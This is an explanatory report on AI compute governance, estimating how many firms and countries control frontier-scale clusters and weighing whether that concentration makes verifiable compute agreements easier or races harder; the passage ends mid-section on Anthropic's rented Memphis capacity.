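# How many actors control frontier-scale AI clusters, and whether their small number makes compute agreements easier

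## What a compute agreement would ask, and why the number of parties matters

Compute is the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI systems. Training the most capable systems takes so much compute that only a few firms, most of them American, can do it. Since about 2023, researchers and policymakers have proposed agreements that would limit this compute, or at least make its use visible to outsiders, so that dangerous systems are not built before anyone knows how to make them safe. Advocates point out that few parties would have to agree. Critics answer that when the parties are a few strong rivals, none of them dares to slow down first.

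### One cluster and its units

Developers train AI models on clusters, which are thousands of specialised chips connected by a fast network to work as one machine, usually in one data center. A frontier-scale cluster is large enough to train a model that rivals the best of its time. One is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a directory of such sites. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, lists an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents, 1,037 megawatts of power for the cluster's computers and a capital cost of $39.3 billion.

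A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. People measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second, which is a regular source of confusion. If a run keeps N chips busy for t seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of s FLOP per second but achieves only a fraction u of it, then the run uses

C = N × s × u × t

FLOP in all. At New Carlisle N × s comes to about 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If New Carlisle ran at a third of its peak, it would get through that much arithmetic in about ten hours. (The peak figure is for low-precision, 8-bit arithmetic, and GPT-4's training probably used something slower, so this flatters the newer cluster somewhat.)

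The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up chips of different makes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a cluster's peak performance by that of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which are slower. Amazon had nearly half a million of them running in late 2025, and Epoch AI counted those as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The count ignores memory and networking, so two clusters with the same count may not be equally good at training.

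Power is the easiest quantity for outsiders to estimate, because cooling equipment and generators are visible from above. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts; San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That ranking put New Carlisle first in the world among tracked sites in November 2026. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

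The choice of unit would matter to an agreement, because New Carlisle may well not rank first by compute. Epoch AI had projected that Colossus 2, a site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, would pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026 while using less power than New Carlisle. A compute threshold that covered one site in 2024 would cover dozens by now if nobody revised it. The largest data center in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled about every seven months.

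### What the parties might promise

The mildest commitment is to report where clusters are, who owns them and how much compute they hold. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to do this until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An international version could track chips instead of clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketches a registry in which chipmakers and resellers would record every transfer of an advanced chip, so that an auditor could see roughly how many each party holds. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, describes reporting individual training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the compute would check for that notice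 before granting access.

Reports are of little use if nobody can check them, so an agreement might also require parties to admit inspectors. Belfield describes auditors who send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing else about the work. In-person visits would confirm that the chips match the reports and that nobody has tampered with them. But states and firms regard what happens inside these data centers as secret. The UN board found that experts disagreed widely about whether hardware could verify the work without exposing it. Optimists thought this could be achieved in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

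*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the agreement's rules apply. Above the threshold, some proposals require audits and allow the work to be paused, others would have a single international laboratory do the work, and a few ban it. The threshold is only a first filter for danger, and it needs regular revision because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. It is also hard to check. The formula above includes time, so a small cluster that runs for long enough can exceed a limit that a large one exceeds in a day. Checking compliance therefore requires knowing how a party has used its chips, as well as which chips it owns.

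Capping the number of chips avoids that problem. Sastry and colleagues consider a quota on how many AI chips the world may produce each year, and also a reserve, run by one or more governments, that would buy most new chips and release or lease them at a chosen pace. Inspectors would mostly have to count chips. But the chips that train new models also run existing ones for users, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged that running models took up most of the available AI compute. A cap would therefore restrict ordinary use as well as frontier training. They also expect a quota to raise prices and do the most harm to those who already struggle to afford compute.

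### Agreements among firms and agreements among states

Either firms or governments could make these promises, and the number of parties depends on which. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five leading frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), meaning firms or divisions that train the most capable models. All five are American firms or divisions of them, so an agreement among them would leave out China. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would have only two parties and could bind every firm in both countries.

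Firms can move quickly. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But under competition law, a joint decision by rivals to hold back a product is suspect whatever the motive. Nine days later, Scripps News reported that an antitrust suit accused the four of coordinating to slow AI, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The firms want an exemption from antitrust law, which Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Even a lawful pact among firms would not bind a company that stayed outside, and its members would have little means of punishing one that cheated.

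Within its borders, a state can enforce a bargain between firms through its power to license, inspect, fine and seize. States, like firms without a regulator, have no authority above them to enforce a bargain. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers still want international agreements because the hardware supply chain and the harm both cross borders, and because states competing with one another may neglect safety if they don't collaborate.

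### The case that few actors make agreement easier

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, gave this argument its best-known form. They hold that compute suits governance because outsiders can detect it, its owners can deny it to others, anyone can count it, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Several steps in making AI chips have fewer than three suppliers. They found "only tens of organizations" at the frontier of AI development, and much of the relevant compute in a relatively small number of data centers. They wrote that all this makes the field more governable. The UN board wrote that because compute is concentrated, a system to verify agreements would need "buy-in from a smaller number of players". Belfield goes further and expects that international governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

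Three separate claims travel together here. They rest on different facts, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

**Bargaining is easier with fewer parties.** Five parties have 10 pairwise relationships to manage, while fifty have 1,225. Each additional party brings its own demands and perhaps a veto, and stalling is easier to notice in a small group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, builds on this reasoning. The United States and China would be the initial members of its executive council, and the drafters expect the agreement to be most responsive and flexible if the number of parties stays low. Sastry and colleagues say little about bargaining. They remark in a footnote that spreading compute to many states could make international coordination harder, but most of their argument concerns what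 a government can see and enforce.

Having fewer sites makes monitoring easier, and a building that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds such sites in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, then checks them against permits and company statements. Its directory covers 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, few enough for a modest inspectorate to visit. But the directory is a private effort based on public material, and in December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI also often cannot tell who is using a site.

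A small number of parties also doesn't guarantee a small number of sites. Epoch AI lists more than fifteen, finished or under construction, for Google DeepMind alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that large training runs usually take place in one or a few data centers, but that nothing fundamental requires this. If splitting a run across twenty sites cost 30% more, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it.

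**There are few suppliers to control.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology: each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Unlike the rest of the argument, this part does not require chip buyers to consent, because whoever controls the suppliers can cut off a party that refuses to sign or breaks the agreement. Sastry and colleagues note that this also has a drawback, because a buyer that fears being cut off has a strong reason to smuggle chips or build its own supply chain.

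The UN board switches from one of these to another within a few lines. TSMC's share of chip production measures concentration among suppliers, and we can infer little from it alone about how many governments would have to accept inspection.

### The case that few strong rivals race harder

Suppose there are only three or four developers, all close together, and each believes the first to reach some level of AI will gain an enormous commercial or military advantage. Each then has a real chance of winning, which one of fifty firms would not have. A leader could lose its place by pausing for a month, or win the race by cheating for that long. The argument is that each developer gains more by going faster when its rivals are few and close, and researchers have used formal models of races to try to make this exact. Racing here means speeding up development or cutting safety work for fear that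 a rival will get there first.

Two parties are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that both stop, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading labs in July. Earlier that week, staff of the competing firms had published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) found it striking that people from companies "locked in fierce competition" had agreed on anything of the kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, had already written in a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risks from AI systems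 that act on their own. Amodei saw legislation as the only solution, which suggests that having so few firms may not be enough for them to settle the matter among themselves.

Distrust may grow in a small group too. When one rival's secret project could decide the outcome, each side has to plan for the worst it can imagine the other doing. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength put American politicians under pressure to build more missiles. The mistake happened even though only two parties were involved. Sastry and colleagues use the example to argue for making compute visible, which they think would usually calm a race but could sometimes speed one up. They also doubt that rules on the pace of AI could span rival geopolitical blocs.

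*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of coordination failures, treats the presence of several players as one of the conditions for an AI race. On this view, going from many developers to a few does not remove the problem. The paper considers a single global project as a remedy, but also describes why states would resist one. They have competing interests, guard their sovereignty, and would not trust each other over who controlled it.

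### Evidence that could separate the two claims

The number of leading AI developers, the distance between them and the size of the prize have all changed together, so AI's history alone can't show which of these matters. Models and laboratory experiments can hold some of them fixed while varying the others. If the small number itself helps, cooperation should fall as players join while the stakes and the players' relative strength stay the same. If closeness drives racing, two equals should cooperate less than a larger group with one clear leader and several stragglers. These factors are harder to separate in past agreements. An agreement kept by a small group would be strong evidence if the members were near-equals competing for a large prize, but weak evidence if none of them badly wanted what they were bargaining over. In AI, the informative cases are whether the firms' slowdown of 2026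 holds without a government to enforce it, and whether the United States and China, the smallest possible number of parties, can agree on a limit that each can check.

Whether an agreement holds may also depend on things other than the number of parties. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that could pause frontier AI together. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. Having few sites to watch should lower the cost of monitoring, but a fierce contest for a large prize could shrink the gains from cooperating, so both camps could have a point. In one of Gan's worked examples, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9 and then fails, even though the number of parties stays at two. It fails because growing compute lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, which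 leaves less time to respond.

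## How many firms and countries hold frontier-scale computing power

The parties to a compute agreement could be the companies that own AI chips, the developers that use them, or the countries where they are located. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips. Five developers use the most compute for frontier models, and only Google and Meta are in both groups. Two countries host about 82% of the world's AI compute, with about 72% in the United States and about 10% in China.

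### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes more than 70% of it to five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), the companies with the largest fleets of data centers. Their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to a quarterly series from Epoch AI. Data for early 2026 were not yet final.

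Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, which Google designs for itself, and without them it would not rank first. Meta has about 2.3 million. Below the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had about 850,000, and SpaceXAI (then called xAI) had about 550,000. All Chinese companies together had roughly 1.1 million, on a narrow definition.

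These companies rarely disclose how many chips they hold, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. It uses Nvidia's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but it does not say how much each of them spends. For that, Epoch AI relies on financial analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is roughly 21% of its data center revenue. Large buyers also get a discount. If they make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, then each dollar buys them

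(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With h at about a half and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips, and Epoch AI raises its counts to match.

The analysts' figures mostly date from 2024, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate them to 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as the year before. It adjusted them using each company's capital spending. For example, if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. This adjustment is sensible, but it is a judgment call. The total for the five companies is more certain than the split between them, because Nvidia's own statements constrain the total.

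Epoch AI cannot individually list the owners of about a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Most of these owners are probably neoclouds, the dozens of young cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI credits a data center to the technology company that controls it, even where outside investors own part of the building or the chips. Epoch AI's totals count chips sold, some of which were not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

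### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so a count of owners leaves out two of the most important developers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a separate count of users, which covers all the compute that five developers use for research, training and running their models. The figures are medians in H100-equivalents, each with a range that Epoch AI expects to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

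| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× |

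The five rows rest on very different kinds of evidence, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. The OpenAI row is fairly well supported, because OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity and a second method gives a similar estimate. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix, with a short delay for installation. As a check, it also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures.

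The estimate for Anthropic relies on an internal memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a little less than for OpenAI because around half of Anthropic's fleet consists of Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. The memo gives Anthropic about 75% of OpenAI's power, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic spending only about 42% as much as OpenAI that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it. Two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably gave it between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible.

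For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI knows roughly what the parent company owns and has to guess how much goes to frontier work. Google's fleet of about 5 million H100-equivalents shrinks to 3.4 million after an allowance for chips that were not yet running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI supposes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, so that

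0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

of the running fleet counts as DeepMind's, or 1.58 million. The true fraction could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta poses the same difficulty, because much of its compute picks the posts and advertisements that its users see. Epoch AI gives its frontier lab about half and calls the estimate "vibe-sy".

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to count, since nearly all of it was at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, which the parent company, SpaceX, has described to investors. Even so, Epoch AI has given two medians for the end of 2025, 615,000 and 635,000. The higher one, from its documentation, accounts for a one-in-three chance that part of a second phase at Colossus 2 was already running.

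All these numbers also depend on what counts as a developer's own compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control and could not use for research. Epoch AI excludes that capacity from OpenAI's total. It includes the equivalent capacity in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for the chips and books the revenue. Including or excluding this capacity can change either developer's total by 10% to 25%. An agreement that capped each developer's compute would have to specify whether it counts.

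Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the table, although both have divisions that train large models. Epoch AI thinks these divisions are well behind the labs at Google and Meta and presumes that they use much less compute, but it has no estimate for either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says they might still be "quite compute-rich", given the size of their parent companies. Either company could also start competing with the frontier labs quickly, since it already owns the chips and would only have to stop renting some of them out.

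The table is a year old, and in this industry that is a long time. There is no comparable set of estimates for late 2026, but there are several partial figures:

- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Chips keep getting cheaper for the computing they do, so Epoch AI expects its capacity to more than triple.
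- Anthropic's bill for the second quarter of 2026 was reportedly around $6 billion, nearly as much as for the whole of 2025. Its additions include about 280,000 H100-equivalents rented from SpaceX and 200,000 more at the Indiana site in the first half of the year.
- SpaceX's two Memphis sites had reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by September. After the part rented to Anthropic, that left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI in the middle of the year, and a further 280,000 or so were due to go to Google from October.

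Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each at the end of 2026. That would be roughly another fourfold increase in H100-equivalents, to about 7 million for OpenAI and nearly 5 million for Anthropic. Anthropic would then use about as much computing power as Google, the world's largest owner, had a year earlier, and OpenAI would use about 40% more than that.

### The effective number of developers

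A plain count of five treats SpaceXAI as the equal of OpenAI, which used nearly three times as much compute. The effective number of actors corrects for this. Divide each developer's compute by the total for the group to get its share s, square the shares, add them up and take the reciprocal:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N would be 5 if the five developers had equal shares, and close to 1 if one of them had nearly everything. The five medians for the end of 2025 add up to 6,127,000, so the shares are 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. The squares of these shares sum to 0.222, so N is 1/0.222, or about 4.5.

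The uncertainty in the estimates changes this only modestly. N would fall to 3.6 if DeepMind were at the top of its 90% range and the other four were at the bottom of theirs. It would rise to 4.9 if the five were as equal as their ranges allow. Each case requires several independent errors to coincide, so the likely range of N is narrower.

Who belongs in the group makes more difference:

| Developers counted | Plain count | Effective number |
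|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 3 | 2.9 |
| The four that endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 (all but Meta) | 4 | 3.6 |
| All five | 5 | 4.5 |
| All five, plus Microsoft and Amazon at an assumed 500,000 each | 7 | 5.8 |

In every row the effective number is close to the plain one. The leading developers had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, and none was far ahead of the others. The critics expect racing to be worst when developers are this evenly matched. The balance may already be changing. If OpenAI and Anthropic did quadruple their compute in 2026, DeepMind and Meta tripled theirs in step with the world's stock, and SpaceXAI kept about 1.1 million, the effective number would drop to about 4.1. There is little evidence for the DeepMind and Meta assumptions, though, and Google could give DeepMind more compute at any time.

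### How much compute China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered data on known AI supercomputers and found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%, the figure usually given for China that year. These shares reflect where the machines were located, not who owned or used them. The dataset covered only a modest part of the world's AI supercomputers, and the paper reports uncertainty about whether an earlier rise in China's share, to about 40% at the start of 2022, really happened.

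A year later Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, or about 1.1 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. Comparing this figure directly with the earlier one overstates any fall in the share, because a little under half of the difference comes from Epoch AI leaving out smuggled chips in China and chips there made by Chinese companies other than Huawei.

Smuggled chips account for most of the missing computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records provide some of the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Adding the 660,000 to the official 1.1 million brings China to about 9% of the world total, and perhaps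 another 200,000 from smaller Chinese chipmakers brings it to nearly 10%. In October 2026 Epoch AI used a different method, tracing where chips had gone since 2022 through customs and production data, and also arrived at about 10% for China. The remaining gap between 10% and 15% probably reflects the patchy 2025 sample and how fast Americans have been building since.

None of this includes the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to add up every source:

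| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total, about 2.8 million, is roughly 14% of the world's compute. It is close to the old 15% only by coincidence, since more than a third of it lies outside China. A companion article estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and also reached about 2.8 million. The two researchers worked separately and compared notes only at the end, so the agreement is some evidence for the figure, although both describe the uncertainty as large. For example, ChinaTalk raised its median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000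 because of a single US prosecution over smuggled servers.

The computing power that Chinese companies rent is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives only a range, from the about 670,000 H100-equivalents that press reports indicate Chinese companies rent to the about 9 million available for commercial rent worldwide, excluding what the leading American labs use. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these distant chips for large training runs, citing the delay in the connection. That seems a weak reason, because the chips in a training run must exchange data quickly with one another, and the engineers' distance from them hardly matters.

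#### The Chinese developers

Both estimates treat China as a single block, so there is no Chinese counterpart to the table of American developers. Information about six leading companies is uneven.

**ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, is probably the largest buyer. It spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, and planned to spend $14 billion in 2026 if Beijing allowed it. This spending is a poor guide to computing power because the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it is good at running trained models. ByteDance also rents chips abroad, and the most important unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips is a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

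Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the major buyers of the roughly one million Nvidia chips that legally reached China in 2024. Alibaba and Tencent also have projects in Southeast Asia. Alibaba's T-Head unit has sold an estimated 470,000 of its own chips, but these are slow and amount to about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

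Huawei supplies most of the Chinese-made compute, about 700,000 H100-equivalents across two types of chip. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. Huawei also runs large data centers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch ranked as the largest AI data center in the world. If Colossus 2 then held around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger had about 80,000, nearly as many as the world's largest AI data center had in September 2024.

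DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develop some of China's best-known models, are much smaller companies, and neither estimate gives a figure for them. The national total still limits how much computing power each company could have. If the six companies shared all 2.8 million H100-equivalents equally and nobody else in China used any, each would have about 470,000, less than SpaceXAI had. One of them, most likely ByteDance, may well have more than that, but the others would then average less.

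China's effect on the effective number of actors depends on who would sign an agreement. If the six Chinese developers would each sign separately, adding them to the five American developers raises the number from 4.5 to 8.3, on those generous assumptions. If China's government would sign for all of them, China counts as one actor and the number rises only to 4.9.

### The US rule on remote access

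Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad because US law did not treat renting as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, took the position in 2009 that its rules do not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license to acquire advanced chips wherever it operates, as BIS guidance confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese developer in Malaysia could therefore rent from a local company the same chips that it could not buy without a license.

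A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know that it will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to Chinese customers. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is also covered. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

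"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 and its 8-bit operations, this gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

so the threshold is equal to about 758 H100s. At a third of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about fifteen months to get through the arithmetic that went into GPT-4. The rule therefore reaches far below frontier scale and covers a great deal of ordinary commercial rental. Splitting the work between sites does not help a customer, because the threshold applies to the sum across "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share their resources and workloads.

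The requirement also applies when an operator changes customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". To make diversion harder, the rule adds a license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American parent companies.

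Nvidia had begun to limit overseas cloud rentals to Chinese customers before the rule appeared. Downing (2026) reported on November 9, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to meet a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

If BIS granted no licenses and nobody evaded the rule, China would lose the roughly one million H100-equivalents it rents, and its share of the world's compute would fall from about 14% to about 9%. The actual loss will be smaller because BIS can grant licenses, small rentals remain legal, and the rule applies only when a provider knows who its customer is. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, exporters can also apply case by case to sell certain chips to China, as long as total shipments of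 a product to China and Macau stay below half of what American customers receive. King reports a limit of 75,000 chips per customer for one such product, Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the best chips.

### Other countries

About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. That is over 3 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for several frontier-scale clusters. But much of it belongs to American companies or serves foreign tenants, as in Johor, so a country can host far more compute than it controls.

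Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales category covers projects that foreign governments support to gain their own computing power, and it made up about 15% of the company's data center revenue in 2025. The name is misleading because companies own most of these projects. Nvidia named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main source of this revenue, and did not include any Gulf state. Governments own little of this hardware worldwide, and private owners held about 85% of the computing power in the 2025 supercomputer dataset.

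The European companies Nebius and Nscale are among the larger neoclouds, but CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, spread over many sites and customers. No European cloud company, therefore, came close to the compute of a leading American developer at the end of 2025. There is less evidence on the Gulf. Gulf investors have put a good deal of money into AI, but Epoch AI's ownership data do not list a Gulf owner separately, and any Gulf holdings fall within the quarter of Nvidia's sales that the data do not assign to an owner.

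So for now, an agreement about frontier-scale compute could work without a third state as a developer, though it might still need several as hosts of computing clusters. Malaysia, for example, has no frontier developer of its own, but inspectors would need its permission to enter and check what ByteDance was running in Johor.

### Whether concentration is rising

Ownership became more concentrated through 2024 and 2025, as the hyperscalers' share rose from 63% to 71%. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, however, Nvidia reported that its other customers had led its growth, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales to 53%. One quarter of one supplier's sales is not enough to establish a trend, but SpaceX has since expanded, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs outright in 2026, so more developers may end up owning their chips.

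The effective number of developers among the five fell from 4.6 at the end of 2024 to 4.5 at the end of 2025, which suggests their compute was split slightly less evenly, but the change is far smaller than the error in the estimates. Their combined share of all the AI compute ever sold rose from about 22% to about 31% over the same period.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which two developers start with a combined 20% and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Their growth would have to slow before then, because they cannot keep outpacing the supply of chips once they use most of it. But if the trend holds for even two or three years, a cap on the world's chips would mainly affect a handful of frontier developers,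 whereas in 2025 it would have mostly affected other users.

The hardware gap between countries is widening. China's share of chip ownership has shrunk, and Huawei is unlikely to reverse this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. One country already holds 72% of the compute and another holds 10%, so the effective number of countries is at most about 1.9, even if the remaining 18% is scattered among many small holders.

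## Who can stop the work on a cluster: owners, tenants, chip suppliers and governments

The power to stop a training run is divided among several parties, which a count of firms or countries does not show. A run needs a developer to run the code, an owner to keep the chips switched on, a supply of power and a government that allows it. If any one of these is withdrawn, the run ends at that site. Stopping the developer is harder, because it can save its half-trained model and continue somewhere else. It stops entirely only if it decides to, its government orders it to, or all the owners it rents chips from act together. An agreement could therefore need one party to sign or a dozen, depending on which of these it relies on.

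### Anthropic and its landlords

SpaceX owns and runs Colossus 1, the older of its two Memphis sites. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of it, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and soon rented part of Colossus 2 as well. SpaceX, which is also one of Anthropic's main rivals, was then training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to a passage from its prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

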